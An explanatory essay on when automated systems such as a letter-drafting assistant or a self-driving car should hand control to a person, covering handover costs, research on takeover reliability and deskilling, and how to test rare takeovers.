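The letter to the cousin shows how the cheapest unit depends on the reorientation cost. Assume that the letter has 20 sentences and that the woman takes 30 seconds to write one. The program is unsure about sentences 8, 10, 12, 15, 17 and 19. If it sends a query for each of them, and she needs 60 seconds to reorient each time, she spends

6 × (60 + 30) = 540 seconds

If she takes over once at sentence 8 and writes the remaining 13, she spends

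60 + 13 × 30 = 450 seconds

If she restarts, she has no draft to read and needs 20 × 30 = 600 seconds. She could also take over twice, for sentences 8 to 12 and 15 to 19, which covers all six difficult sentences and takes 2 × 60 + 10 × 30 = 420 seconds. These totals leave out the time she needs to read the cousin's letter.

If each reorientation takes r seconds, the six queries and the single long takeover cost the same when

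6r + 180 = r + 390

5r = 210

r = 42

The queries take less total time than the long takeover only if the fixed time per handover, r, is under 42 seconds. More generally, if writing a sentence takes w seconds, k separate queries take as long as one takeover of m sentences when r = w × (m − k) / (k − 1).

| Her total time if reorienting takes | 20 s | 60 s | 120 s | 240 s |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Six single sentences | 300 s | 540 s | 900 s | 1,620 s |
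| Two stretches of five | 340 s | 420 s | 540 s | 780 s |
| The last 13 sentences | 410 s | 450 s | 510 s | 630 s |
| Restart | 600 s | 600 s | 600 s | 600 s |

With all four options available, single queries take her the least total time if her reading time is at most 30 seconds, the two stretches if it is 30 to 90 seconds, and the long takeover if it is 90 to 210 seconds. Beyond 210 seconds, she would do better to start again, because reading the seven finished sentences takes her longer than writing them.

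The result also depends on the writing time, and people may write faster once they get going. If each sentence in a long run took her 25 seconds instead of 30, the break-even between the six queries and the long takeover would fall from 42 seconds to 29.

### When some reorientations are quicker than others

She probably won't need the same time to reorient for every query. Suppose she needs 60 seconds for the first, with 18 seconds to put aside her other work and open the letter and 6 seconds to read each of the seven sentences. The time she needs for later queries then depends on what she does between them.

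| Between queries, she | Reorienting | Writing | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| stays in the letter and reads only the new sentences | 96 s | 180 s | 276 s |
| does other work but remembers the letter | 186 s | 180 s | 366 s |
| forgets the letter and rereads all of it each time | 558 s | 180 s | 738 s |

So the same six queries can take much less time than the long takeover or much more than a restart. Both the queries and the long takeover include the same first reorientation, so the comparison depends on the other five. If those total more than 210 seconds, an average of 42 each, the long takeover is faster. The program can write its next sentence almost instantly, so it should send the next query while she still has the letter open. If she has gone, it may be better to hand over the rest when she returns.

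The number of further queries is also unknown at sentence 8. If the program's estimate is five, handing over everything saves time when reorienting takes longer than 42 seconds. The break-even rises to 90 seconds for an estimate of three and 330 seconds for an estimate of one. The program could make this estimate by drafting several endings and counting the places where its confidence is low. The count might be too high, because her answer about the loan could settle several of those places at once.

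KC and Budathoki's results suggest that where the handover happens matters, as well as how long the prefix is. Successors working from code alone needed the most steps when the first agent had run a test, failed it and begun a repair. The successor could not tell what had failed or what the unfinished repair was for. For one model, the median at these points was 122 events, compared with 99 across all handover points.

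### What each choice does to the labels

As well as affecting time, the unit handed to the person taking over determines how much of the program's text can influence her and what a developer can learn from the sentences she writes.

| Unit | Program's sentences already in the letter | Labels |
|---|---|---|
| Six single sentences | 7 to 13 | 6, all at points where the program was unsure |
| Two stretches of five | 7 to 9 | 10, including the 6 difficult ones |
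| The last 13 sentences | 7 | 13, increasingly following her own words |
| Restart | None, if she hasn't seen the draft | 20, of which the program could have written 14 |

The six single sentences contain the most information per word, but they also have the most label bias, because she writes each one just after reading the program's text. In a long takeover, only her first few sentences directly follow the program's. The rest increasingly follow her own plan, though the program's opening may still influence that plan. The restart shows what she would have written alone, but not how she would fix a letter that the program had begun badly.

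Robots seem to learn more from stretches of human control within a task than from full demonstrations. Tang and Zhi compared the two on seven tasks, using robots that initially succeeded in 31 per cent of trials on average. Ten extra full demonstrations took 466 seconds of human control per task and raised the success rate to 56 per cent. Two rounds of AutoIntervene took 123 seconds and raised it to 80 per cent. When people instead chose when to take over and hand back, they spent 180 seconds and the robots reached 69 per cent. Tang and Zhi suggest that people kept control too long and added examples of things the robot could already do. The times include only the seconds of control, so a person who had to come from another room for each takeover would save less time.

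A restart need not return to the beginning of the task. In Hu, Wu and colleagues' *RaC* (2025), the operator moves the robot back to a familiar position, then demonstrates the step that was going wrong. The episode ends there, so the data exclude later steps from situations that the robot and operator created together. Hu and colleagues report better results than the previous best method with a tenth of the data and collection time, on tasks such as putting a shirt on a hanger. Moving back is often easier for the robot to learn than doing the step correctly, and it allows another attempt.

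The woman could similarly delete back to the last sentence she would have written herself and continue from there. She still has to finish a real letter, but the developer can leave the later sentences out of the training data.

A designer can also reduce the person's share of the work by sending deferrals elsewhere. *Easy-IIL* (2026) reports that an assistant expert cut the human effort of operating a robot by a factor of 9 to 10 with comparable results. This would help less with the letter, because only the woman knows whether she wants to lend the money.

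People also differ in how much they want to take over. Guo and colleagues found that some users seldom stepped in, and when they did, they stepped in late and finished the task themselves. Others stepped in earlier and gave control back after a few steps. The program could therefore let the woman choose to write one sentence, the rest of the paragraph or the rest of the letter, with the option that takes the least effort overall as the default.

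### Where to make the cut

**A natural boundary is a good place to hand over**, because a person who returns after a finished step has less to remember. *Opportune moments for task interruptions* (Hirsch, Moretti and colleagues, 2025) cites several studies in which interruptions between subtasks did less harm than interruptions during one. The paper's own experiment partly supports this. In it, 48 students sorted digits in a fixed order of six quick subtasks, which the researchers expected them to remember as two groups of three. Interruptions between the groups did less harm than interruptions just before the last subtask of the first group. But interruptions after the first subtask also did less harm, although they fell inside a group.

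The obvious place to hand over a letter is the end of a paragraph. The program should at least finish or delete a half-written sentence before it defers. A coding agent could stop before it starts a repair, or undo the repair and leave a note about the failed test. Handing back should also happen at a natural break, because a program that resumes in the middle of the woman's paragraph may spoil what she was building up to.

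**An agent should defer before any action that is hard to undo.** Some users in Guo and colleagues' study stopped the agent before it had done anything wrong, because they feared a mistake they could not reverse. Deferring only when the agent is unsure will not prevent such mistakes, so the designer should list the actions that always need a person, such as sending a message, paying or deleting a file. The list should include promising money, even in a draft, because the agent will write the sentences that follow to fit the promise.

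**The handover should come early enough to leave the person a real choice.** One way to check is to list the answers the person might give and work out how much time and work each would take from that point. If the woman would have to rewrite four of the program's warm sentences to refuse the loan, but none to agree to it, refusing would take her two minutes longer. In a car, the equivalent is to check which manoeuvres are still possible when the driver takes the wheel.

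These rules can conflict. The end of the third paragraph is a natural boundary and comes before any promise, but by then the tone already favours one answer. The last rule should usually take priority, because a badly placed cut adds some seconds to the woman's reading, whereas a late one can change her decision.

For this letter, the best place to hand over is before the first sentence. The cousin's request is in the letter the program is answering, so the program can start by asking the user whether she wants to lend the money. She then has no draft to read, and the program can write an opening that suits her answer. This works only for questions the program can predict. If it tried to settle everything in advance, it would also ask about many sentences it could have written well without her help.

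## Keeping takeovers reliable when they are rare

As a system improves, it defers less often. Cohen and colleagues proved that their imitator's queries diminish toward zero, and a car that learns to handle roadworks stops asking for help with them. The person who receives a request has therefore gone longer without needing to pay attention and has had less recent practice, as Bainbridge foresaw.

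Rarer takeover requests can mean fewer accidents even if drivers fail a larger share of them. Suppose a car issues 50 requests a year and its driver fails 2 per cent of them, or one a year. If a better version issues only 5 a year, the driver would have to fail more than 20 per cent of them for failed takeovers to increase. Designers need to know how much the failure rate rises as requests become rarer, but most experiments can't show this because their participants take over several times within an hour or two.

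### Attention and recent practice

*Towards computational simulations of behavior during automated driving take-overs* (McDonald, Alambeigi and colleagues) reviewed 83 articles on takeovers and found that repetition made people take over faster in nearly every study that looked at it. Repetition also made crashes less likely. One analysis cited in the review found that the improvement is logarithmic, so going from one takeover to two helps as much as going from four to eight. In another experiment, drivers made more steering corrections after a takeover than when they drove by hand, but the difference disappeared after ten takeovers.

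However, these studies measured gains within a session, so they don't show how much of the benefit would remain for a car owner who gets a takeover request twice a year.

The evidence on attention is less consistent. In one study that McDonald and colleagues describe, people detected fewer hazards and reacted more slowly as a 40-minute simulated drive went on. In another, drivers were slower to look at the road after 20 minutes than after 5, but no slower to take over. Several others found no delay from tiredness. Even 40 minutes is far shorter than the months an owner might go without a takeover request.

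### When the system does not ask

In a *silent failure*, the system reaches its limit without issuing a takeover request, usually because it cannot detect the problem, so the driver has to notice it without help. For example, a camera-based system may classify a tar seam as a lane marking with high confidence and steer the car along it.

Few researchers have directly studied how to keep rare takeovers reliable. The closest study in McDonald and colleagues' review is a 2014 simulator experiment by Merat and colleagues, in which the automation switched off once the driver had looked away from the road for 10 seconds. Drivers took about 10 to 15 seconds to resume control, or 330 to 500 metres at 120 km/h, and about 40 seconds to steady the car. They controlled it worse than drivers whose automation switched off on a fixed schedule. Merat and colleagues deliberately chose the worst moment, so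 these times may be longer than for a failure at a random moment.

More capable automation may also make silent failures harder for drivers to recover from. Strand and colleagues (2014) compared cars that controlled only their speed with cars that also steered. After a complete failure, drivers whose cars had also been steering were more likely to pass the last point at which they could avoid a crash.

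A test that uses only one type of failure can't represent all of them. In *Predicting takeover response to silent automated vehicle failures*, Mole, Pekkanen and colleagues (2020) found that how long drivers took to respond, and how they corrected the steering, depended on how severe the steering failure was and how much else they had to think about.

Writing programs can also fail silently. Cohen and colleagues' imitator asks for help when its leading candidates disagree, so if they all make the same mistake, it continues without asking. A program that failed this way on the letter to the cousin would promise the £2,000 in a fluent sentence, without highlighting a gap. The woman would have to catch the mistake by reading the letter, but in the simulation with AI-drafted replies, physicians left the errors in two-thirds of the faulty drafts.

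### Skill that goes unused

The best-known evidence of lost skill comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor uses a camera to look for growths in the large intestine. In *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025) studied four Polish centres that introduced AI to mark possible growths on the screen. The AI ran only on some days, and they compared examinations done without it in the three months before and the three months after it arrived. Doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer, in 28.4 per cent of 795 patients before and 22.4 per cent of 648 patients after.

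Patients were not randomly assigned to the two periods. Those in the later period were slightly younger, and adenomas are more common in older people, but the fall remained after Budzyń and colleagues adjusted for age and sex. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning, points out that the season, a longer trend or other changes in the mix of patients could also explain the fall. The number of advanced adenomas, which are more dangerous, hardly changed.

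The 19 doctors had nearly 28 years of experience on average, and after they began using AI they still did almost half of their examinations without it, so it seems unlikely that they forgot within three months how to recognise an adenoma. If the fall is real, they may have searched less thoroughly, which would be a problem of attention more than skill.

Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026) found no such fall in a later trial, reported in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*. They followed 13 Norwegian doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before, during and after a period with AI. The six experienced doctors found a polyp of at least 5 millimetres in 28.3 per cent of patients before, 26.7 per cent during and 27.2 per cent after. The seven less experienced doctors did better with the AI, but their results after the AI period were no better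 or worse than before it, once adjusted for differences between patients.

The Norwegian results make a large, lasting loss less likely, although all the doctors went through the phases in the same order and the study counted polyps instead of adenomas. The results are less reassuring about rare takeovers, because someone who takes over once a year never gets past the first few attempts. The last phase averaged about 174 examinations per experienced doctor, so its results could hide poor performance in the first few.

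Randomised experiments have found a much quicker effect in people solving short problems. In *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance*, Liu, Christian and colleagues (2026) gave some participants an AI assistant that would supply the answer on request. After 5 to 12 problems they removed it without warning, and everyone had to solve three more problems alone.

| Experiment | People analysed | Solved alone after AI help | Solved by people who never had AI |
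|---|---|---|---|
| Fractions | 305 | 57% | 74% |
| Fractions, repeated | 585 | 71% | 77% |
| Reading comprehension | 168 | 76% | 89% |

The repeated experiment gives better evidence on fractions because the original excluded people who solved fewer than 3 of the first 12 problems, and weak participants with AI could pass that test by copying. People who had lost the AI also skipped more problems, though the difference was not significant in the repeat. Their pay didn't depend on their answers, so they had less reason to keep trying than a driver facing a crash.

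How people used the AI may matter. In the repeat, those who mainly asked for answers later solved 65 per cent alone, while those who asked for hints solved 76 per cent, about the same as people without AI. But participants chose how to use it, so the two groups may have differed in other ways. Liu and colleagues also cite two randomised trials from 2025. Bastani and colleagues found that high-school students who practised mathematics with GPT-4 later did worse without it, though the effect was smaller when the AI acted as a tutor. Barcaui found a lasting loss among undergraduates.

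All these people were still learning or relearning. The comparison groups improved partly because they practised while the others copied. An experienced driver would lose less from 15 minutes without practice.

Good results from a person and a system working together are also a poor guide to how well the person will do alone. In *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (Wu, Belem and colleagues, 2026), 124 people put six objects in order using five clues. In the middle of the session, some could give up points to see where an object belonged. Predictions based on that middle period overestimated how well those who had used the help would do later without it. People who had been able to get help for few points ended up as accurate as people who never had it, but took 112 seconds per puzzle instead of 92. If a takeover allows little time, that delay alone could make it fail.

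### Measuring readiness

If readiness varies this much, the system could try to measure it before handing over. *When Context Dominates* (Azimi, Hakiminejad and colleagues, 2026) tested 38 drivers in a simulator while recording their skin conductance, heartbeat variation and blood oxygen at the front of the brain. Each driver took over six times, after watching the road with no other task, holding a conversation or doing a memory exercise. The hazard was either a pedestrian stepping into the road or a crashed car.

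The time drivers took to get clear depended far more on the hazard than on any other task they were doing. With no other task, they took about 15 seconds from their first input to get clear of the pedestrian and about 8.5 seconds for the crashed car. Neither the conversation nor the memory exercise changed these times significantly. Practice may explain some of the difference between the two hazards, because the pedestrian came earlier in the session.

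Unexpectedly, drivers showed fewer skin responses during the conversation and the memory exercise than when they only watched the road, and they rated the memory exercise as less demanding than having nothing to do. Azimi and colleagues suggest that waiting for rare trouble is itself a strain, so a driver with no other task may not be calm and ready. They propose giving drivers a light, structured task but did not test whether it would improve takeovers.

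They also did not show that the signals predict a good takeover. They reported no analysis linking a driver's signals to how that driver then drove, and they started timing at the driver's first input, which leaves out the delay after the request. Their recommendation that cars combine several kinds of sensor therefore goes further than their results. Liang and colleagues found that awareness predicted a quick button press better than it predicted good driving, which is another reason for caution.

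### Noticing, understanding and acting

A takeover can fail because the person doesn't notice the need for it, doesn't understand the situation in time or does the wrong thing. The probability of success is

P(notices) × P(understands in time, given that they noticed) × P(acts correctly, given that they noticed and understood)

With invented values of 0.98, 0.95 and 0.90, this is

0.98 × 0.95 × 0.90 ≈ 0.84

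Out of 1,000 takeover requests, 20 go unnoticed. Of the 980 people who notice, 49 don't understand in time, and of the remaining 931, 93 do the wrong thing. That leaves 838 successes, so about one takeover in six fails even though each step succeeds at least 90% of the time.

Each figure after the first has to be a conditional probability, measured only among people who got through the earlier steps. Of all 1,000 people, 93.1 per cent notice and understand. Multiplying by that figure instead of 95 per cent would count the 20 missed requests twice.

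The figures must also come from the same kind of people in the same conditions. Multiplying a noticing rate from drivers who were reading by an action rate from drivers who were watching the road gives a reliability estimate that applies to neither group.

Improving one step can lower the measured success rate of the next. Suppose 20 of 1,000 people miss the request, 95% of the rest understand it in time, and 90% of those who understand act correctly, giving about 838 successes. If a louder alarm reached the 20 and they understood as often as the others, the total would rise to 855. But they were probably the sleepiest, and if only half of them understood in time, the total would be about 847. Halving the wrong actions instead would raise it to 884.

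The formula counts a lucky success as a failure. A driver may change lanes without looking and find the lane empty, as in Gold and colleagues' experiment. A test has to sometimes put a van in that lane, or it will count such drivers as reliable.

When a system fails silently, a person can be much less likely to notice. If the person catches a third of the errors, as the physicians did, overall reliability cannot exceed about 0.33, however well the person then acts.

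### Testing takeovers that hardly ever happen

Participants should know that a test may come in the next few months, but not when. The wait before the test should match the time between requests in real use. If owners will get one takeover request a month, each participant needs to go about a month without one, so 300 trials would take 300 people a month each. A design that needs less of participants' time assigns them at random to waits of a day, a week or a month and checks whether failures increase with the wait.

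On a real road, the car can request a takeover when it doesn't need one, and keep driving if nobody responds. This safely tests whether the driver notices the request. Dangerous situations, including silent failures of different severity, should be staged in a simulator.

Some trials should contain a planted error in the prefix. The letter might thank the cousin for repaying an earlier loan that is still unpaid, or the simulated car might be following the vehicle ahead too closely when it defers. Planted errors should be rare, because people who expect them read more carefully. Before the letter goes out, the program has to remove any planted errors the woman missed.

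The testers should then count failures by cause.

| Cause | In the car | In the letter |
|---|---|---|
| Did not notice | No glance at the road and no touch of the controls within the time budget | Did not open the draft before the reply was due |
| Did not understand in time | Put the nearest cars in the wrong places when the screen went black | Could not state what the cousin wanted or what the draft had promised |
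| Acted wrongly | Moved into an occupied lane, or braked hard without need | Sent an answer that contradicted her stated decision, or left the planted error in |

Blacking out the screen to check people's understanding ends the takeover, so testers can do it only in a random subset of trials. Suppose 95 per cent of the people who noticed the request pass this check, and in the other trials 85.5 per cent of those who noticed it act correctly. If nobody acted correctly by luck without understanding, the rate of correct action among people who understood is 0.855 / 0.95 = 0.90.

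With the invented figures, 300 trials would produce about 49 failures: 6 people who did not notice, 15 who did not understand in time and 28 who acted wrongly. The designer could not tell from the total alone whether to change the alarm, the time budget or the training.

Even a perfect result proves less than it seems to. If the true failure rate is p, the chance of no failures in 300 independent trials is (1 − p)³⁰⁰. Setting this equal to 5 per cent gives

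p = 1 − 0.05^(1/300) ≈ 0.0099

If testers see no failures in 300 trials, the true failure rate could still be as high as about 1 per cent, at 95 per cent confidence. A single failure would raise that limit to about 1.6 per cent. To lower it to 0.1 per cent, the testers would need about 3,000 trials without a failure.

The trials also have to be independent. If thirty people take over ten times each, they provide 300 trials, but nine-tenths of these come from people who have just practised. In the extreme case where each person always succeeds or always fails, the 300 trials count as only 30 independent ones, and the limit is 9.5 per cent.

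### Four remedies and their costs

Practice episodes have the best evidence, since even a second takeover goes noticeably better than the first. Ten simulated takeovers every three months, at three minutes each, would take a driver two hours a year. A company can require that of its employees, but private owners would probably not bother. Explaining the takeover process in advance takes less time, and McDonald and colleagues report that it shortens the first takeover. Practice requests on the road need no simulator, but each one interrupts the driver and may teach them that requests are unimportant. The letters that the woman occasionally writes from a blank page to provide clean training data also serve as writing practice. If she writes 100 letters a year and starts one in 20 from a blank page, at ten minutes each, they would take her 50 minutes a year.

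Periods of manual work are harder to justify. Wu and colleagues found that people who worked longer on each puzzle before asking for help gained more skill, but that is only a correlation. In Poland, detection fell even though doctors were still doing almost half their examinations unaided. Manual periods can also harm patients. Budzyń and colleagues cite a combined analysis of 20 randomised trials in which AI raised the adenoma detection rate by 8.1 percentage points. At that rate, if a hospital switched the AI off for one examination in ten, doctors would find adenomas in about 8 fewer patients per 1,000. Even if this completely prevented the 6-point fall in unaided detection, it would increase overall detection only if the AI was unexpectedly unavailable in more than about 13.5 per cent of examinations.

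The balance may be different in a car, because driving by hand on a quiet road takes little effort and a failed takeover can kill. Manual driving maintains steering skill and judgment, but it doesn't give the driver practice at taking over after watching a film instead of the road.

Readiness monitoring costs money, reduces privacy and produces false alarms. Suppose a driver is unready 2 per cent of the time, and a monitor detects 90 per cent of those moments but also raises a false alarm in 5 per cent of the others. In 1,000 checks, it will correctly flag 18 moments and wrongly flag 49, so nearly three-quarters of its warnings will be false, and drivers may learn to ignore them. The sensors also have to work every day, and even in Azimi and colleagues' laboratory, data-collection errors made nine of the 38 drivers' brain recordings unusable. Detecting closed eyes with a camera is a more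 realistic aim than measuring whether the driver understands the traffic.

An automatic safe stop protects against takeover requests that go unnoticed. Of the 162 failures in the hypothetical 1,000 requests, it would deal with the 20 in which nobody responded, and perhaps some of the 49 in which the driver was still working out what was happening. It can't help once a driver has taken control and steered into an occupied lane, but keeping the car's emergency braking active after the handover could prevent some of those crashes. McDonald and colleagues cite evidence that collision warnings combined with automatic braking roughly halve front-to-rear crashes in ordinary driving. A safe stop requires equipment that still works after a fault, and the stationary car may endanger the traffic behind it.

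A safe stop also does nothing about silent failures, because the system has to detect a problem before it can stop. If it drafts a message promising the cousin the money and flags no doubt, the draft looks finished and will be sent unless promises of money are on the list of actions that always need the woman's approval.
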